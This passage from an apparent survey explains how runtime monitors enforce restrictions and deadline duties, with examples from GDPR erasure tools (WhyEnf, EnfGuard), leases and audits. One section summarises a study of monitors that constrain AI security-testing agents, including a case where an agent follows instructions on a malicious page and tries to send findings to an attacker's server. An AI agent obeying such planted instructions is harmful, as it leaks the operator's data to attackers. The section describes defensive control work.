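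Ligatti and colleagues had concluded that a monitor can enforce a rule that programs must release resources within a limit. Khoury and Hallé correct this, showing that the rule is enforceable only if the monitor can both prevent and cause every event between the acquisition and the release. If the limit is in seconds, those events include clock ticks, which do not meet this condition.

For a deadline duty, the useful power is to cause the required event. If a monitor can delete the record itself shortly before the end of day 90, it does not need B to act. Some usage control tools work this way.

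A guarantee can also come from outside the monitor. Ligatti and colleagues describe a policy that a program must close every resource it opens before it exits. A monitor that can only halt programs cannot normally enforce this. But if someone has already edited every program to close its resources at each exit, the monitor can safely let programs open them. Schneider points out more generally that a program needs no monitoring if someone can analyse it and prove that it complies. So if A could prove that B's software always deletes records on day 60, A would not need a monitor to enforce the deadline.

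### Obligations that recipients break by acting

The second premise, about doing nothing, holds for duties but not for restrictions. If B must not share the record for 30 days, B breaks the restriction by sending it to someone. The restriction has the same form as the login policy, so a monitor that every outgoing message passes through can enforce it.

The monitor on A's own computers cannot stop B from sending the data to other agencies, because B's messages do not pass through it. Even a monitor on B's machines has to recognise every way of sending data. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that a rule against sending works only if its author has found them all. Khoury and Hallé say that a monitor can enforce Schneider's rule against sending after reading a file only if it can prevent every event that might break the rule. A monitor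 that can only refuse can therefore enforce restrictions if it is in the right place, but even there it cannot enforce a duty with a deadline.

Some duties must be done before another act rather than by a date, such as "File last month's report before you request another record." Requesting another record first would break this duty, and the monitor can refuse that request. This follows from the condition of Basin and colleagues, and it fits Schneider's finding that limits in execution steps are enforceable but limits in seconds are not. Such a rule is useful only while the recipient wants something more from the provider, because if B never requests another record, it never has to file the report.

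A provider could go further and refuse the recipient everything except performing the duty. Méry and Merz considered defining obligations this way and rejected the idea as too strict. A user who has to change a password regularly can do so only after logging in, so a ban on every other action would also ban the login. They find it conceivable that the system could refuse everything but the password change once the user has logged in. Even then, a user who does not log in would keep the old password.

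### Refusing everyone or stopping early

By never releasing a record, a monitor that can only refuse can ensure that nobody breaks the 90-day rule. Pretschner and colleagues' definition of "enforceable" requires soundness but not transparency, so A could already enforce the rule this way. The proof that such a monitor cannot enforce a deadline duty must therefore assume that enforcement requires transparency as well.

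Schneider notes that a monitor enforcing a policy also enforces any looser policy that follows from it, and that the strictest policy of all permits no traces. Khoury and Hallé likewise point out that if a monitor may prevent every event, with no limit on how much it removes, it can let nothing happen and so enforce any policy that the empty trace satisfies. They say this may not be very useful, and argue for a stronger notion of transparency that would also limit what a monitor may do to traces that break the policy. They think a practical monitor should remove only the offending actions.

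Refusing everyone denies the data to recipients who would have complied. Suppose twenty agencies ask for records and nineteen would delete them on time. Refusing all twenty prevents one breach and stops nineteen legitimate pieces of work. A cannot refuse only the one that would break the rule, because all twenty make the same promise when they ask. Refusing everyone may still be the right choice if a single breach would be very harmful, but then A is giving up on sharing the data rather than enforcing a condition on its use.

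The monitor could instead permit the access and stop B's system shortly before the deadline. In the model of Basin and colleagues, a monitor can stop a system only when it intercepts a suppressible event, so it cannot stop an idle one. A real monitor could use a timer. But however late it acts, some recipients would have performed the duty in the time left, and stopping their systems prevents them from doing so. If the monitor waits until no recipient could still perform the duty in time, the deadline has passed.

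Stopping the system also leaves the purpose of the duty unmet. The delivery policy applies only if the system keeps running, so a monitor that shuts the system down after three ticks satisfies the policy's wording, but the requester still receives nothing. Similarly, if A's monitor shuts down B's computer on day 90, the record is still on the disk.

### The same limits in two systems from 2026

*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) presents BPFence, a working tool that distinguishes between preventing operations and observing them. The tool uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, when particular events occur. At some points in the kernel, these programs run before an operation completes and can block it, while at others they run afterwards and can only report what happened.

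In BPFence, an administrator writes a policy and chooses whether to raise an alert, deny the operation, or kill the process when a process breaks it. Before the policy runs, a compiler works out how the policy could be broken. The compiler accepts any of the three responses if the breach would be an event that the kernel can block, but only an alert if it would be a missed deadline or an event that the kernel can only observe.

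Galletta's main example is an attack that spreads from one machine to another. A process reads a private key for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, then connects to another machine on the SSH port, and then tries to run a command. Each step is harmless on its own. BPFence records the earlier steps and kills the process at the third. Galletta then adds a rule that a process must close every file within five seconds of opening it. Even if the kernel can block both opening and closing, a process can break this rule by letting the deadline pass, so the compiler no longer allows the combined policy to kill anything. To keep killing processes that attempt the attack, the administrator would have to put the five-second rule in a separate policy.

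The monitor gives one of three verdicts on a trace: ok, pending or violated. When a process opens a file, the verdict on the five-second rule becomes pending. If the process closes the file in time, the verdict returns to ok. Otherwise it becomes permanently violated. Neither of the last two verdicts gives the monitor a good moment to block anything, because the process may still comply while the verdict is pending, and the deadline has passed once it is violated.

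Even detecting the breach requires an extra component. An eBPF program runs only when an event triggers it, and a process that does nothing triggers no events. BPFence therefore has a separate program outside the kernel that checks for expired deadlines at regular intervals.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) applies the theory to AI agents that test computer systems for weaknesses. The operator writes a contract that lists which targets the agent may reach, which actions it may take, how many resources it may use, and where it may send its findings. A monitor checks each action against the contract, taking the agent's earlier actions into account, and blocks any that would break it.

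In an example from David and colleagues, a security firm may test only the subdomains of one website, using two kinds of read-only web request and at most 10,000 requests in total, and may report only to the operator's dashboard. The agent follows a redirect to a different company's domain, and the monitor blocks the request. The agent then follows instructions on a malicious page and tries to send its findings to an attacker's server, and the monitor blocks that too. David and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that the actions the monitor lets through always satisfy the contract, even if the agent is hostile. The proof assumes that every relevant action passes through the monitor.

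Every term in such a contract is a restriction. According to David and colleagues, a monitor that can only block actions can enforce a rule if and only if the rule depends on what the monitor can observe and every breach shows in a finite stretch of the trace. They present this as a framework, and both halves still need to be proved for a particular monitor. "The agent will eventually find a vulnerability" is a liveness property, so such a monitor cannot enforce it.

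Their boundary resembles Schneider's condition without the refinement by Basin and colleagues. It works in their model because the monitor can block every event, and the passing of time is not an event. They leave time limits, such as the dates of the engagement, for an extension. If an operator added the rule "report every serious finding within 24 hours", a breach would be visible in a finite trace that included the passing hours, so the rule would appear to meet the boundary condition. The monitor could ensure that a declared report went only to the dashboard, but it could not make the agent send one.

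## Performing the duty for the recipient, or letting the permission lapse

Agency A's policy requires two nearly identical notices to the citizen, and A can be sure only of the one it sends itself. A could avoid relying on B by performing B's duty itself. Where A cannot do that, it can grant short-lived permissions, so that B soon loses access if it stops complying. The proof about clock ticks does not rule out either remedy, because it covers only monitors whose sole power is to refuse actions. A monitor that performs duties can do more than refuse, and an expiring permission relies on the clock continuing to run.

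### Causing the required event

Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt developed the first remedy in *In the Nick of Time* (2016). Their proactive monitor can issue commands even when nobody has made a request. In earlier approaches, policy authors specified by hand what the system should do after a breach. The 2016 monitor works out from the policy which duties are about to fall due and performs them before the deadline, using functions the system already has, such as its delete command.

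The researchers wrote their policies as dynamic condition response processes, which link events by rules such as "after this event, that one must happen within so many days". The state of a process includes the duties still pending. They proved that a computer can always decide whether such a policy is enforceable, and gave an algorithm that finds a sequence of actions to discharge the duties about to fall due. Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt (2024) also applied the approach to finite automata, which are simple state diagrams.

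These policy languages treat an event as something that either happens or does not. They cannot express a rule that links each request to the particular record it concerns, when the number of possible records has no limit. In 2024, Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, removed this restriction and built a tool called WhyEnf. One of their examples is the right to erasure in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Whenever a user asks an organisation to delete an item of data, the organisation must delete it within 30 days. In the notation of the agencies' rules, this is

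$$G\big(\forall c,d,u.\ \mathrm{request}(c,d,u) \Rightarrow F^{\leq 30}\,\mathrm{delete}(c,d,u)\big)$$

The symbols $\forall c,d,u$ mean "for every category $c$, data item $d$ and user $u$". As before, $G$ means "at every step from now on" and $F^{\leq 30}$ means "within 30 days".

Whoever sets up the tool must also specify what the monitor can do about each event. In the researchers' case study, the monitor can cause deletions and suppress uses of data. It can only observe a user's request for deletion, a user's consent, and the organisation's claim to have another legal ground for using the data. WhyEnf then checks whether these powers are enough to enforce the policy. For example, a rule that one event must be accompanied by another is enforceable only if the monitor can suppress the first or cause the second. The 30-day rule passes the check because the monitor can cause the deletion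 and the deadline is finite.

Causing events also helps with duties that have no deadline, which a monitor cannot enforce by refusal. One GDPR rule in the study requires an organisation to eventually delete everything it collects. A monitor can enforce this by choosing its own deadline, such as 200 days. But it will then delete data that the organisation would have deleted on day 300, so it is not transparent. Hublet and colleagues proved that no monitor in their model can avoid this, because only safety properties can be enforced transparently.

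### A short log, step by step

In *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025), Hublet, Lima and colleagues introduced a successor called EnfGuard and traced the method on a small example. The rule is that an event $B(x)$ must follow every event $A(x)$ within 30 time units, where the letters name events, not the two agencies. $A(1)$ could be a request to delete item 1, and $B(1)$ its deletion. The monitor can only observe $A$, but it can cause $B$.

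The researchers' log has just two events, $A(1)$ at time 0 and $B(2)$ at time 50. The table below adds $A(3)$ and $B(3)$ to show what happens when the system performs a duty by itself.

| Time | Event in the system | What the monitor does | Duties in its queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $A(1)$ | Adds a duty | $B(1)$ by 30 |
| 5 | $A(3)$ | Adds a duty | $B(1)$ by 30, $B(3)$ by 35 |
| 12 | $B(3)$ | Strikes off the duty | $B(1)$ by 30 |
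| 13 to 29 | None | Checks the queue before each tick and waits | $B(1)$ by 30 |
| 30 | None | Causes $B(1)$ before the clock moves to 31 | None |
| 50 | $B(2)$ | Nothing, since no duty concerns item 2 | None |

The monitor cannot prevent the tick to 31, which would otherwise complete a breach, but it acts just before it. Similarly, under the 30-day deletion rule, if a user asks for a deletion on day 10 and the organisation does nothing, WhyEnf waits until day 40 and then deletes the item.

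The monitor waits until the last moment in order to be transparent, since the organisation might still delete the item itself. But the GDPR also requires erasure "without undue delay", and a monitor that always waits 30 days may not satisfy that. In *Enforcing the GDPR* (2023), Hublet, Basin and Krstić therefore wrote the duty in two versions. The monitor erases the data as soon as the request arrives in the "zealous" version and waits up to 30 days in the "lazy" one. They thought the zealous version might be closest to the spirit of the law but left the question open. Waiting also leaves no time to try again if the deletion fails, so a cautious operator could set the monitor's deadline a few days early.

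For the method to work, the monitor must finish before the next tick. If $t$ is the time between two ticks, Hublet and colleagues require

$$t > \delta_S + 2\,\delta_{SE} + \delta_E$$

Here $\delta_S$ is the longest time the system needs to report events and process the monitor's commands, $\delta_{SE}$ is the longest time a message takes to travel between the system and the monitor, and $\delta_E$ is the longest time the monitor takes to decide. If these are 20, 5 and 15 milliseconds, the ticks must be more than 45 milliseconds apart. A rule that counts in days easily meets this condition, but one that counts in milliseconds would not.

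An event that the monitor causes can also create new duties. If an organisation has shared data with others, erasing the data creates a duty to notify them, so the monitor has to cause the notices too. Some policies would make the monitor cause events forever, such as a rule that every $A(x)$ requires an $A(x+1)$. EnfGuard's check rejects such policies before the monitor starts.

### How fast the tools run

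Hublet and colleagues tested WhyEnf on a log from a real job application system, with 5,630 events over 515 days, including eight deletion requests. They had no access to the system, so they replayed the log at high speed and measured how quickly the tool responded. WhyEnf could enforce six of the seven GDPR rules they tried. When each day of the log was replayed in about a fifth of a second, it kept up on all six, and its longest delay was 96 milliseconds. For the deletion rule alone, the longest delay was 19 milliseconds at a much higher replay speed.

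The researchers expressed the seventh rule, data minimisation, as a requirement that an organisation eventually use whatever data it collects. The monitor could not enforce this rule because it could suppress a use of data but not cause one.

EnfGuard supports a richer policy language than WhyEnf, including counts and averages. It was tested on 39 policies, including rules for Nokia's phone data collection campaign, a large distributed computing platform and fraud detection. WhyEnf could handle only 17 of them. EnfGuard processed between 1,000 and 14,000 events a second on simpler policies that needed few commands. On policies with frequent calculations over many events, or where the monitor often had to cause actions, it processed 20 to 200 a second. The real systems behind the Nokia and platform logs produced roughly 100 to 150 events a second on average. EnfGuard failed to keep up with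 real time on one policy, which was for the computing platform.

On the GDPR rules, EnfGuard was up to about 30 times as fast as WhyEnf, handling 810 events a second on the longest formula compared with WhyEnf's 25. On the deletion rule by itself, both tools handled about 3,200 events a second, and WhyEnf was sometimes faster on other short rules. Even WhyEnf, the older tool, is therefore fast enough for many systems that need to work out when to delete something.

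### Six requirements in three web applications

Hublet, Basin and Krstić had already tested whether working software can carry out the monitor's commands, which replaying a log does not test. They adapted a microblogging site, a conference management system and a health record manager to enforce six GDPR requirements.

| Requirement | How the monitor enforces it |
|---|---|
| Use personal data only with consent for that purpose, or on another legal ground | Blocks the use |
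| Stop using data when the person restricts their use | Blocks the use |
| Stop using data when the person objects to the claimed legal ground | Blocks the use |
| Give people access to their data on request | Causes the system to prepare a copy |
| Correct data on request | Causes the correction |
| Erase data on request | Causes the erasure, then notices to any organisations that received the data |

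The first three are restrictions, so refusal is enough. For the other three, the monitor has to make something happen.

To find the data it must erase or correct, the system attaches a unique tag to everything a user enters. The tags follow the data through the program, so any value calculated from an entry carries that entry's tag. When a user asks for an erasure, the system finds every table, row and field with the tag, deletes the contents or resets them to a default value, and reports the erasure to the monitor. The developer can add code that tidies up afterwards, for instance by removing a whole message once its text is gone. Corrections are harder because the system can replace the original entry with the new value, but can only reset the values calculated from it and let the application calculate them again.

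All three applications kept their original functions, and privacy-specific code made up less than a tenth of the total. Ordinary requests, such as showing a page of messages or erasing an entry, took less than 75 milliseconds, which was up to about ten times as long as in a version without privacy enforcement. The system spent 70 to 90% of the time waiting for the monitor's verdicts, and the rest of the processing added at most 10 milliseconds. *Mechanizing Privacy by Design* (Basin, Hublet and colleagues, 2025) gives an overhead of at most 10 milliseconds in its summary of the study, which appears to leave out the waiting.

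These applications used an older monitor, EnfPoly, which acts only when an event arrives. It can order an erasure as soon as a user requests one, but it cannot order one 30 days later if no event arrives to trigger it. The study therefore shows that commands to erase, correct and notify work in real applications, but it does not test the timing of a proactive monitor. The group has since written a library that connects EnfGuard to Python programs, and is using it to build larger web case studies.

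Hublet and colleagues also estimated how much of the law their approach might cover. The GDPR articles for which their system offers at least a starting point appeared in 66% of the violations listed on a public tracking website in May 2023, a figure they call a rough upper estimate. The articles it does not cover include those on security (22% of cases) and on limiting how long organisations store data (9%).

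### What the monitor has to control

A monitor can cause a deletion only on a system that carries out its commands. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) lists the requirements. The system must report every action that the policy treats as observable, and it must be able to cause or suppress every action that the policy treats as causable or suppressible. Deletion is causable, for example, if the system gives the monitor an interface for erasing particular items from its database. A tool such as WhyEnf can check whether the policy is enforceable assuming the monitor has these powers, but a technical expert has to establish whether it does.

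Agency B would therefore have to install such an interface, connect it to every place where the record might be, and leave it running for 90 days. A would no longer depend on B to delete the record, but it would depend on B to keep the monitor connected. If A can inspect B's system before releasing the record, installing the interface can be a provision. Keeping it connected afterwards is still an obligation, which B can break on the first day.

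This change still helps A a good deal when breaches are accidental. A busy office may forget to delete a record on day 90, but it is unlikely to disconnect a monitor by mistake without anyone noticing. The change helps much less against a recipient that wants to keep the data. In the web study, the system can restrain application code that its operators do not trust, because the code runs inside an environment that tracks the data. But an administrator with direct access to the server could copy the database file without the monitor receiving any event.

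The monitor also has to identify every affected item. In the 2025 overview, Basin and colleagues write the deletion rule so that a user's request covers all of that user's personal data. To carry out the request, the monitor needs a complete record of which items are personal data and whose they are. The tags provide this within the web applications. Other systems protect data only while they are in a special database. Tags have a similar limit, because they do not follow a copy into another organisation's system. The monitor can notify that organisation of the erasure, but the organisation then has to act on the notice, which puts the first organisation in A's position again.

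Another problem is that a value combining entries from two users carries both their tags, and erasing it for one user also removes it for the other. Hublet, Basin and Krstić discuss a similar conflict over access, where showing a combined value to one user could reveal something about the other. They put consent first, so a user who asks for their data sees only what the system can show without violating anyone else's consent.

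### Acts that a monitor should not perform

Some acts, such as giving consent, lose their point if a machine performs them for someone. Consider a rule that an organisation may use personal data only with consent or on another legal ground. If the monitor could not suppress uses of data, WhyEnf's check would report this rule as unenforceable and suggest making uses suppressible, or making consent or the claim of a legal ground causable. The second suggestion is logically sound. A monitor that recorded consent before every use would produce a log with no breaches, although nobody had agreed to anything. Basin and colleagues describe this problem and conclude that a monitor must never be able to cause consent.

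The formula does not show the problem, because it treats deletion and consent alike, as events that must appear in the log. Someone who understands the rule's purpose has to decide which events a monitor may cause. A monitor may delete the record because the citizen cares whether it is gone, not who deletes it. A monitor can usually send notices for the same reason. In Park and Sandhu's example of a library subscriber who must file a monthly evaluation, a monitor could submit a blank form on time, but the library wants the subscriber's opinion.

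The monitor cannot perform some other duties because it lacks something they require. If B must report what its statisticians concluded from a record, the monitor could remind them or forward a draft, but only the statisticians could supply the conclusions. For duties like these, the provider needs to give the recipient a reason to act.

### Letting the permission run out

A provider can give the recipient such a reason by making continued access depend on continued performance. Park and Sandhu call such conditions "ongoing obligations". One is the rule about keeping an advertisement on screen, and another could require users to click on an advertisement at least once every 30 minutes or every 20 pages. Use can begin without any check, and the rule applies while it lasts:

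$$\mathrm{stopped}(s,o,r) \Leftarrow \neg\,\mathrm{onB}(s,o,r)$$

Here $s$ is the user, $o$ is the service or data, and $r$ is the kind of use. The term $\mathrm{onB}$ is true while the user meets all ongoing obligations. When it becomes false, the system stops the use.

A monitor can enforce a duty indirectly by making it a condition of something the monitor controls. For example, it cannot make a user click on an advertisement, but it can stop the user's service if they don't.

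A lease is a permission that expires at a set time unless the provider renews it. With an ongoing obligation, the provider has to notice a breach and then send a command or close a connection to stop the use. With a lease, the provider only has to refrain from renewing it. This difference matters most when the two parties lose contact, because the recipient's access continues if an order to stop never arrives, but ends if a renewal never arrives.

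The same feature makes leases hard on recipients who comply. If A's renewal server fails for an afternoon, every recipient loses access, including those that have met all their obligations. A delete command has the opposite weakness, because the record stays in place if the command doesn't arrive. The provider's choice between the two remedies therefore determines whether a broken connection harms the recipient or the person the data describe.

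Renewal can also depend on proof that the recipient has performed a duty. The duty then becomes a provision that the monitor can check before granting the next lease. Park and Sandhu's "global obligations" work in a similar way. For example, a music service subscriber pays each month for the music played. The system adds up the playing time after each session, but an unpaid bill doesn't affect any decision until the payment date. Someone who decides on the first of the month not to pay can therefore keep listening for the rest of the month.

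### How long a recipient can go on after it stops complying

The delay depends on settings the provider can choose. Suppose B has live access to A's database and must log which of its staff look at each record. A gives B 60-minute leases. To renew a lease, B sends a signed statement from its logging program that the log is switched on, and A accepts statements up to 5 minutes old. A's monitor checks open sessions for expired leases every 2 minutes.

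In the worst case for A, B switches off its log immediately after the program produces a statement.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | B's program signs a statement that the log is on, and B then switches the log off |
| 09:05 | B sends the statement, and A renews the lease until 10:05 |
| 10:05 | The lease ends, since B has no new statement to send |
| 10:07 | A's monitor finds the expired lease and closes B's session |

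B therefore has access for up to 67 minutes after it stops complying. If $a$ is the greatest age at which A accepts a proof, $L$ is the length of the lease and $c$ is the time between checks, the longest delay is

$$T_{\max} = a + L + c = 5 + 60 + 2 = 67 \text{ minutes}$$

The delay is usually shorter. If B switches off its log at 09:59, just before it needs a new statement, it loses access 6 to 8 minutes later, between 10:05 and 10:07.

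The renewal procedure can lengthen the delay. If A lets B renew 20 minutes before the old lease ends, and adds the new hour to the end of the old one, the longest delay rises to 87 minutes. A can avoid this by counting each new hour from the moment of renewal. Any difference between the clocks of the computers that grant and check leases may also add to the longest delay.

Shorter leases reduce the delay but require more renewals. With 30-minute leases, the longest delay in the example falls to 37 minutes, and an agency with 200 recipients connected around the clock would handle 9,600 renewals a day instead of 4,800. It would also have less time to repair a fault before compliant recipients lost access. Park and Sandhu's model leaves such choices to the people who build the system. It requires an ongoing obligation to hold the whole time, but lets the system check it at intervals.

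The calculation also assumes that the proof is genuine. If B can produce a signed statement while its log is off, it can renew the lease indefinitely.

### When the recipient wants nothing more

Leases suit duties that matter only during use, such as keeping a log or showing an advertisement. When the use ends, the recipient no longer owes anything, so cutting off access is enough. The duty to delete a record, however, continues after B has finished using the record. If B misses the deadline and A ends B's access to the database, the record is still on B's disk.

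A lease puts pressure on the recipient only while the recipient wants something more, and the rule about filing a report before the next request has the same weakness. If B needed one record for one study, and the study ended on day 20, B loses nothing when A refuses it further records on day 90. Similarly, a library subscriber who has already decided to leave at the end of June has no reason to file June's evaluation, even if renewal depends on it.

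A provider can ask for something in advance that the recipient loses if it doesn't meet its duties. It can also release data in stages, for example by withholding the second half of a set of records until the recipient has met its duties for the first half. But the recipient gets the last part before its last duty falls due, so the provider has nothing left to withhold if that duty isn't met.

Copies also limit leases, because a lease on A's database does not cover a record that B has already saved. B has to fetch a fresh version of $d_2$, the second record in the agencies' example, at least every 30 days, so A has regular chances to withhold it. But if B stops fetching updates, it keeps the last version it received, which gets older.

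A can avoid this by keeping the record on its own server and letting B's statisticians run their calculations there. Every use is then a request to A's monitor, so the lease covers all of them. This gives A more work and B less freedom in how it analyses the data, and staff at B can still write down or photograph what they see. If B needs its own copy, A can send it encrypted and put the lease on the decryption key, but this works only if B has not kept the key or a decrypted copy.

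The two remedies can also support each other. A can make each lease depend on B's deletion interface being connected and responding to test commands. As long as B wants more records, it has a reason to keep the interface running, and A's monitor can delete old records when they fall due. But if B disconnects the interface after receiving the last record it wants, A can no longer delete that record and has nothing left to withhold.

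## Finding out whether a duty was performed

If Agency A cannot delete the record on B's computers and has nothing left to withhold, it can still try to find out whether B deleted it. Klaedtke points out in *Monitoring Security Policies* that detecting a breach is easier than preventing one, because a monitor only has to observe events, not suppress or cause them. For example, a monitor can detect a missed delivery under the delivery policy even though it cannot prevent one. Klaedtke adds that monitoring is useful even for policies that a system can enforce, since the enforcement mechanism may be misconfigured or corrupted.

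Detecting a breach still requires a deadline. *Monitoring the GDPR* (Arfelt, Basin and Debois, 2019) classifies the law's ban on keeping personal data longer than necessary as impossible to monitor because the ban sets no date. B's duty has a date, but A cannot observe whether B has deleted the data.

### Demanding evidence and supplying it

Hilty and colleagues concede that it is hard to imagine a monitor enforcing something it cannot observe. They therefore count a monitor as enforcing a duty if it watches for breaches and responds with some compensation, such as a penalty. If A can observe the duty, such as paying a fee within 30 days, the monitor checks at the deadline and responds if the money has not arrived. They describe three ways to replace a duty that A cannot observe with conditions that A can check.

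In the "pull" strategy, A reserves the right to obtain evidence later, for example by sending an auditor. B grants this right before the release, perhaps in a digitally signed statement, so the grant is a provision. A can use the right after a deadline has passed or, for an unending obligation, whenever it suspects a breach. In the "push" strategy, B agrees to deliver the evidence itself, such as the results of an audit by a trusted third party. B may have to do this either once, before it gets access, or at regular intervals. A can also put the data in an environment that restricts their use, as digital rights management does, although B can re-record anything that leaves that environment.

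Under push, A could require B to send an auditor's certificate of deletion by day 91. A can see whether the certificate arrives, and B is in breach if it doesn't, even if B has deleted the record. Push also requires B to arrange an audit after every release. Under pull, A finds out whether B deleted the record only if it asks. Hilty and colleagues chose pull for their worked example because it lets A skip audits it considers unnecessary.

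Neither strategy reproduces the original duty exactly, a loss the researchers call "the cost of observability". Some obligations are hard to handle with either strategy. For example, to confirm that B has not passed the record on, A might have to audit everyone who could have received it.

### The 90-day rule with an audit

The worked example adds a trusted auditor, T. A gives up trying to make sure that B deletes the record and sets itself a weaker goal: if B has not deleted the record within 90 days, A will penalise B within a further 30 days. In symbols,

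$$@_B[G^{\leq 90}\,\neg\mathrm{del}(d_1)] \Rightarrow @_A[X^{90}F^{\leq 30}\,\mathrm{penalize}(B,\mathrm{pen})]$$

Here $G^{\leq 90}$ means "at every step from now until day 90", $\neg$ means "not", and $X^{90}$ means "90 steps from now". The penalty, $\mathrm{pen}$, might be a lower trust rating or legal action.

Three rules replace the deletion duty, which the formulas call $o_1$. Before the release, B accepts the audit procedure and the penalty:

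$$@_B[\mathrm{snd}(A,\mathrm{accept}(o_1,\mathrm{pull},\mathrm{pen}))]$$

On day 90, A asks T for an audit exactly when its own test, called $\mathrm{investigate}$, comes out true:

$$@_A[X^{90}(\mathrm{investigate} \Leftrightarrow \mathrm{snd}(T,\mathrm{reqAudit}(o_1)))]$$

If T reports a breach on day 91, A penalises B at the next step:

$$@_A[X^{91}(\mathrm{rcv}(T,\mathrm{viol}(o_1)) \Rightarrow X\,\mathrm{penalize}(B,\mathrm{pen}))]$$

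B's acceptance is a provision, which A checks before it releases anything. The other two rules concern only A's own actions, so A can keep them by building its monitor correctly. The argument also needs an assumption about the auditor:

$$\big(@_A[\mathrm{snd}(T,\mathrm{reqAudit}(o_1))] \wedge \neg @_B[P^{\leq 90}\,\mathrm{del}(d_1)]\big) \Rightarrow @_T[X\,\mathrm{snd}(A,\mathrm{viol}(o_1))]$$

The symbol $P^{\leq 90}$ means "at some point in the last 90 days". So if A asks for an audit and B has not deleted the record in that time, T reports the breach a day later.

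Suppose that B keeps the record.

| Day | What happens | What guarantees it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B accepts the audit and the penalty, and A releases the record | A's monitor refuses the release otherwise |
| 90 | A asks T for an audit | A's rule about requests, if $\mathrm{investigate}$ is true |
| 91 | T reports the breach to A | The assumption about T |
| 92 | A penalises B | A's rule about penalties |

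The goal's deadline for A is day 120, so A meets it with 28 days to spare. Hilty and colleagues conclude that the goal follows from the three rules and the assumption, as long as $\mathrm{investigate}$ is true whenever B has broken the duty.

The assumption about T has three parts, and each could fail. T has to be able to tell whether B deleted the record, which in the model means that B has kept no copy anywhere. Whether anyone can establish that is a separate problem. T also has to answer every request within a day. Finally, B has to let T in on day 90, which B agreed to on day 0 but has only promised to do.

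If any of this fails, A may hear nothing from T. A penalises B only if it receives a report of a breach, so B goes unpunished after a refused audit or a lost message, just as it would after a clean audit. A could instead require T to confirm the deletion, and penalise B if no confirmation arrives in time. But B would then be penalised when a confirmation was lost, even if it had complied.

The formula also requires T to report every breach but does not forbid T to report one that never happened, so a mistake by T could lead to a penalty for an innocent B without anyone breaking the rules. A fair policy would forbid false reports, and A could use some of the 28 spare days to hear an appeal. Even when the policy works as intended, the goal covers only the penalty, so the record may still be on B's disk on day 92.

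### Auditing only some recipients

Audits cost money, and Hilty and colleagues suggest that A could order fewer of them by picking cases at random or by investigating only when something arouses suspicion. Either way, $\mathrm{investigate}$ may be false on a day when B is in breach, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Suppose A releases 200 records, ten recipients keep theirs past the deadline, and A audits 40 cases at random. On average A will catch two of the ten, and there is about a one in ten chance that it will catch none. Two breaches in 40 audits would suggest a breach rate of around 5% for the whole group, though a sample that small gives only a rough estimate. A still would not know whether any particular unaudited record was kept past the deadline.

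An audit on suspicion requires some sign that the recipient has not performed its duty. B might, for example, publish a table that it could not have produced without the old record. If B keeps the file but nobody opens it, A has no reason to investigate.

In both cases, the scheme now works mainly by deterrence. Hilty and colleagues note that its success depends on how recipients respond to the possibility of a penalty, but they leave that question, including how large the penalty must be, out of their paper's scope.

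### When no report arrives

Requiring the recipient to report what it does takes less work than auditing it. Although A cannot see whether B has notified the citizen, it can see whether it has received B's report.

A can treat a missing report as a breach only if A knows when a report is due. If B must report every Monday, a report still missing on Tuesday is a breach. If B must report each use of the record, silence may mean that B has not used it, that B used it without reporting, or that the report got lost.

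The timing of the notice also changes what kind of obligation it is. In their work on a policy language, Hilty and colleagues treat "notify the owner after each use" as a duty, but "notify the owner before each use" as a restriction, because it forbids any use that B has not announced. A monitor on B's machines could enforce the "before" version by refusing unannounced uses, but A cannot enforce either version from its own computers.

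Engineers have several standard ways to make a missing report easier to interpret. A heartbeat is a message that a program sends at regular intervals even when it has nothing to report, so a missing heartbeat shows that something is wrong. Reports can also carry sequence numbers, so if 41 and 43 arrive, A knows that 42 is missing. A can acknowledge each report with a receipt. B's program keeps the report until the receipt arrives, and sends the report again if it doesn't. A signed receipt also protects B if A later claims that it never got the report.

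Sequence numbers and heartbeats work better together. If the last report goes missing, no later number exposes the gap, but a heartbeat that carries the latest number does. In the following example, a program on B's computers numbers and reports each use of the record, and every evening it sends A a heartbeat with the latest number.

| Day | What happens at B | What A receives | What A can conclude |
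|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Staff use the record twice | Reports 1 and 2, heartbeat "2" | It has every report |
| Tuesday | Staff use it once, and the report gets lost | Heartbeat "3" | Report 3 is missing, so A asks for it again |
| Wednesday | Nobody uses it | Heartbeat "3" | The program has counted no new use |
| Thursday | The program is off | Nothing | Either the program or the network has failed, or someone has switched the program off |
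| Friday | The program is on again, but a statistician opens a copy on a different computer | Heartbeat "3" | The program has counted no new use |

A receives the same message on Wednesday and on Friday. Heartbeats and numbers account for every use that passes through the program, but cannot reveal one that bypasses it.

A provider also has to decide whom to hold responsible when a heartbeat is missing. In *Scalable Offline Monitoring*, Basin, Caronni and colleagues (2014) checked rules for more than 35,000 computers with access to sensitive resources at Google. One rule required each computer to update itself at least once every three days unless it was switched off or disconnected from the company's network. Each computer logged an "alive" event at least every 20 minutes while it was running, and a "net" event at least as often while it was connected.

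The formula applies to a computer that is connected now, was also connected 10 to 20 minutes ago, and was running one to two days ago. If such a computer has not updated itself in the last three days, it has to contact the update server within 20 minutes. The monitor can thus distinguish a computer that skipped its update from one that was switched off all week. But if someone disabled the program that logs these events, the computer would appear to be switched off, and the rule would no longer apply to it.

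### Judging a duty as events arrive

Someone still has to compare the reports with the policy. *Monitors for Usage Control* (Hilty, Pretschner and colleagues, 2007) presents a program that does this for many obligations at once. A signalling mechanism on the recipient's side observes what the recipient does and sends signals to an obligation monitor on the provider's side, which works out a verdict.

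The monitor uses the researchers' earlier definition of a breach, and a breach triggers the penalty. It treats an obligation as fulfilled once every possible future would satisfy it. If B must delete a record within 30 days and does so on day 12, the obligation is fulfilled and the monitor can stop tracking it. A limit of five plays for a song, with no end date, can never be fulfilled, so the monitor has to keep tracking it unless the customer breaks it.

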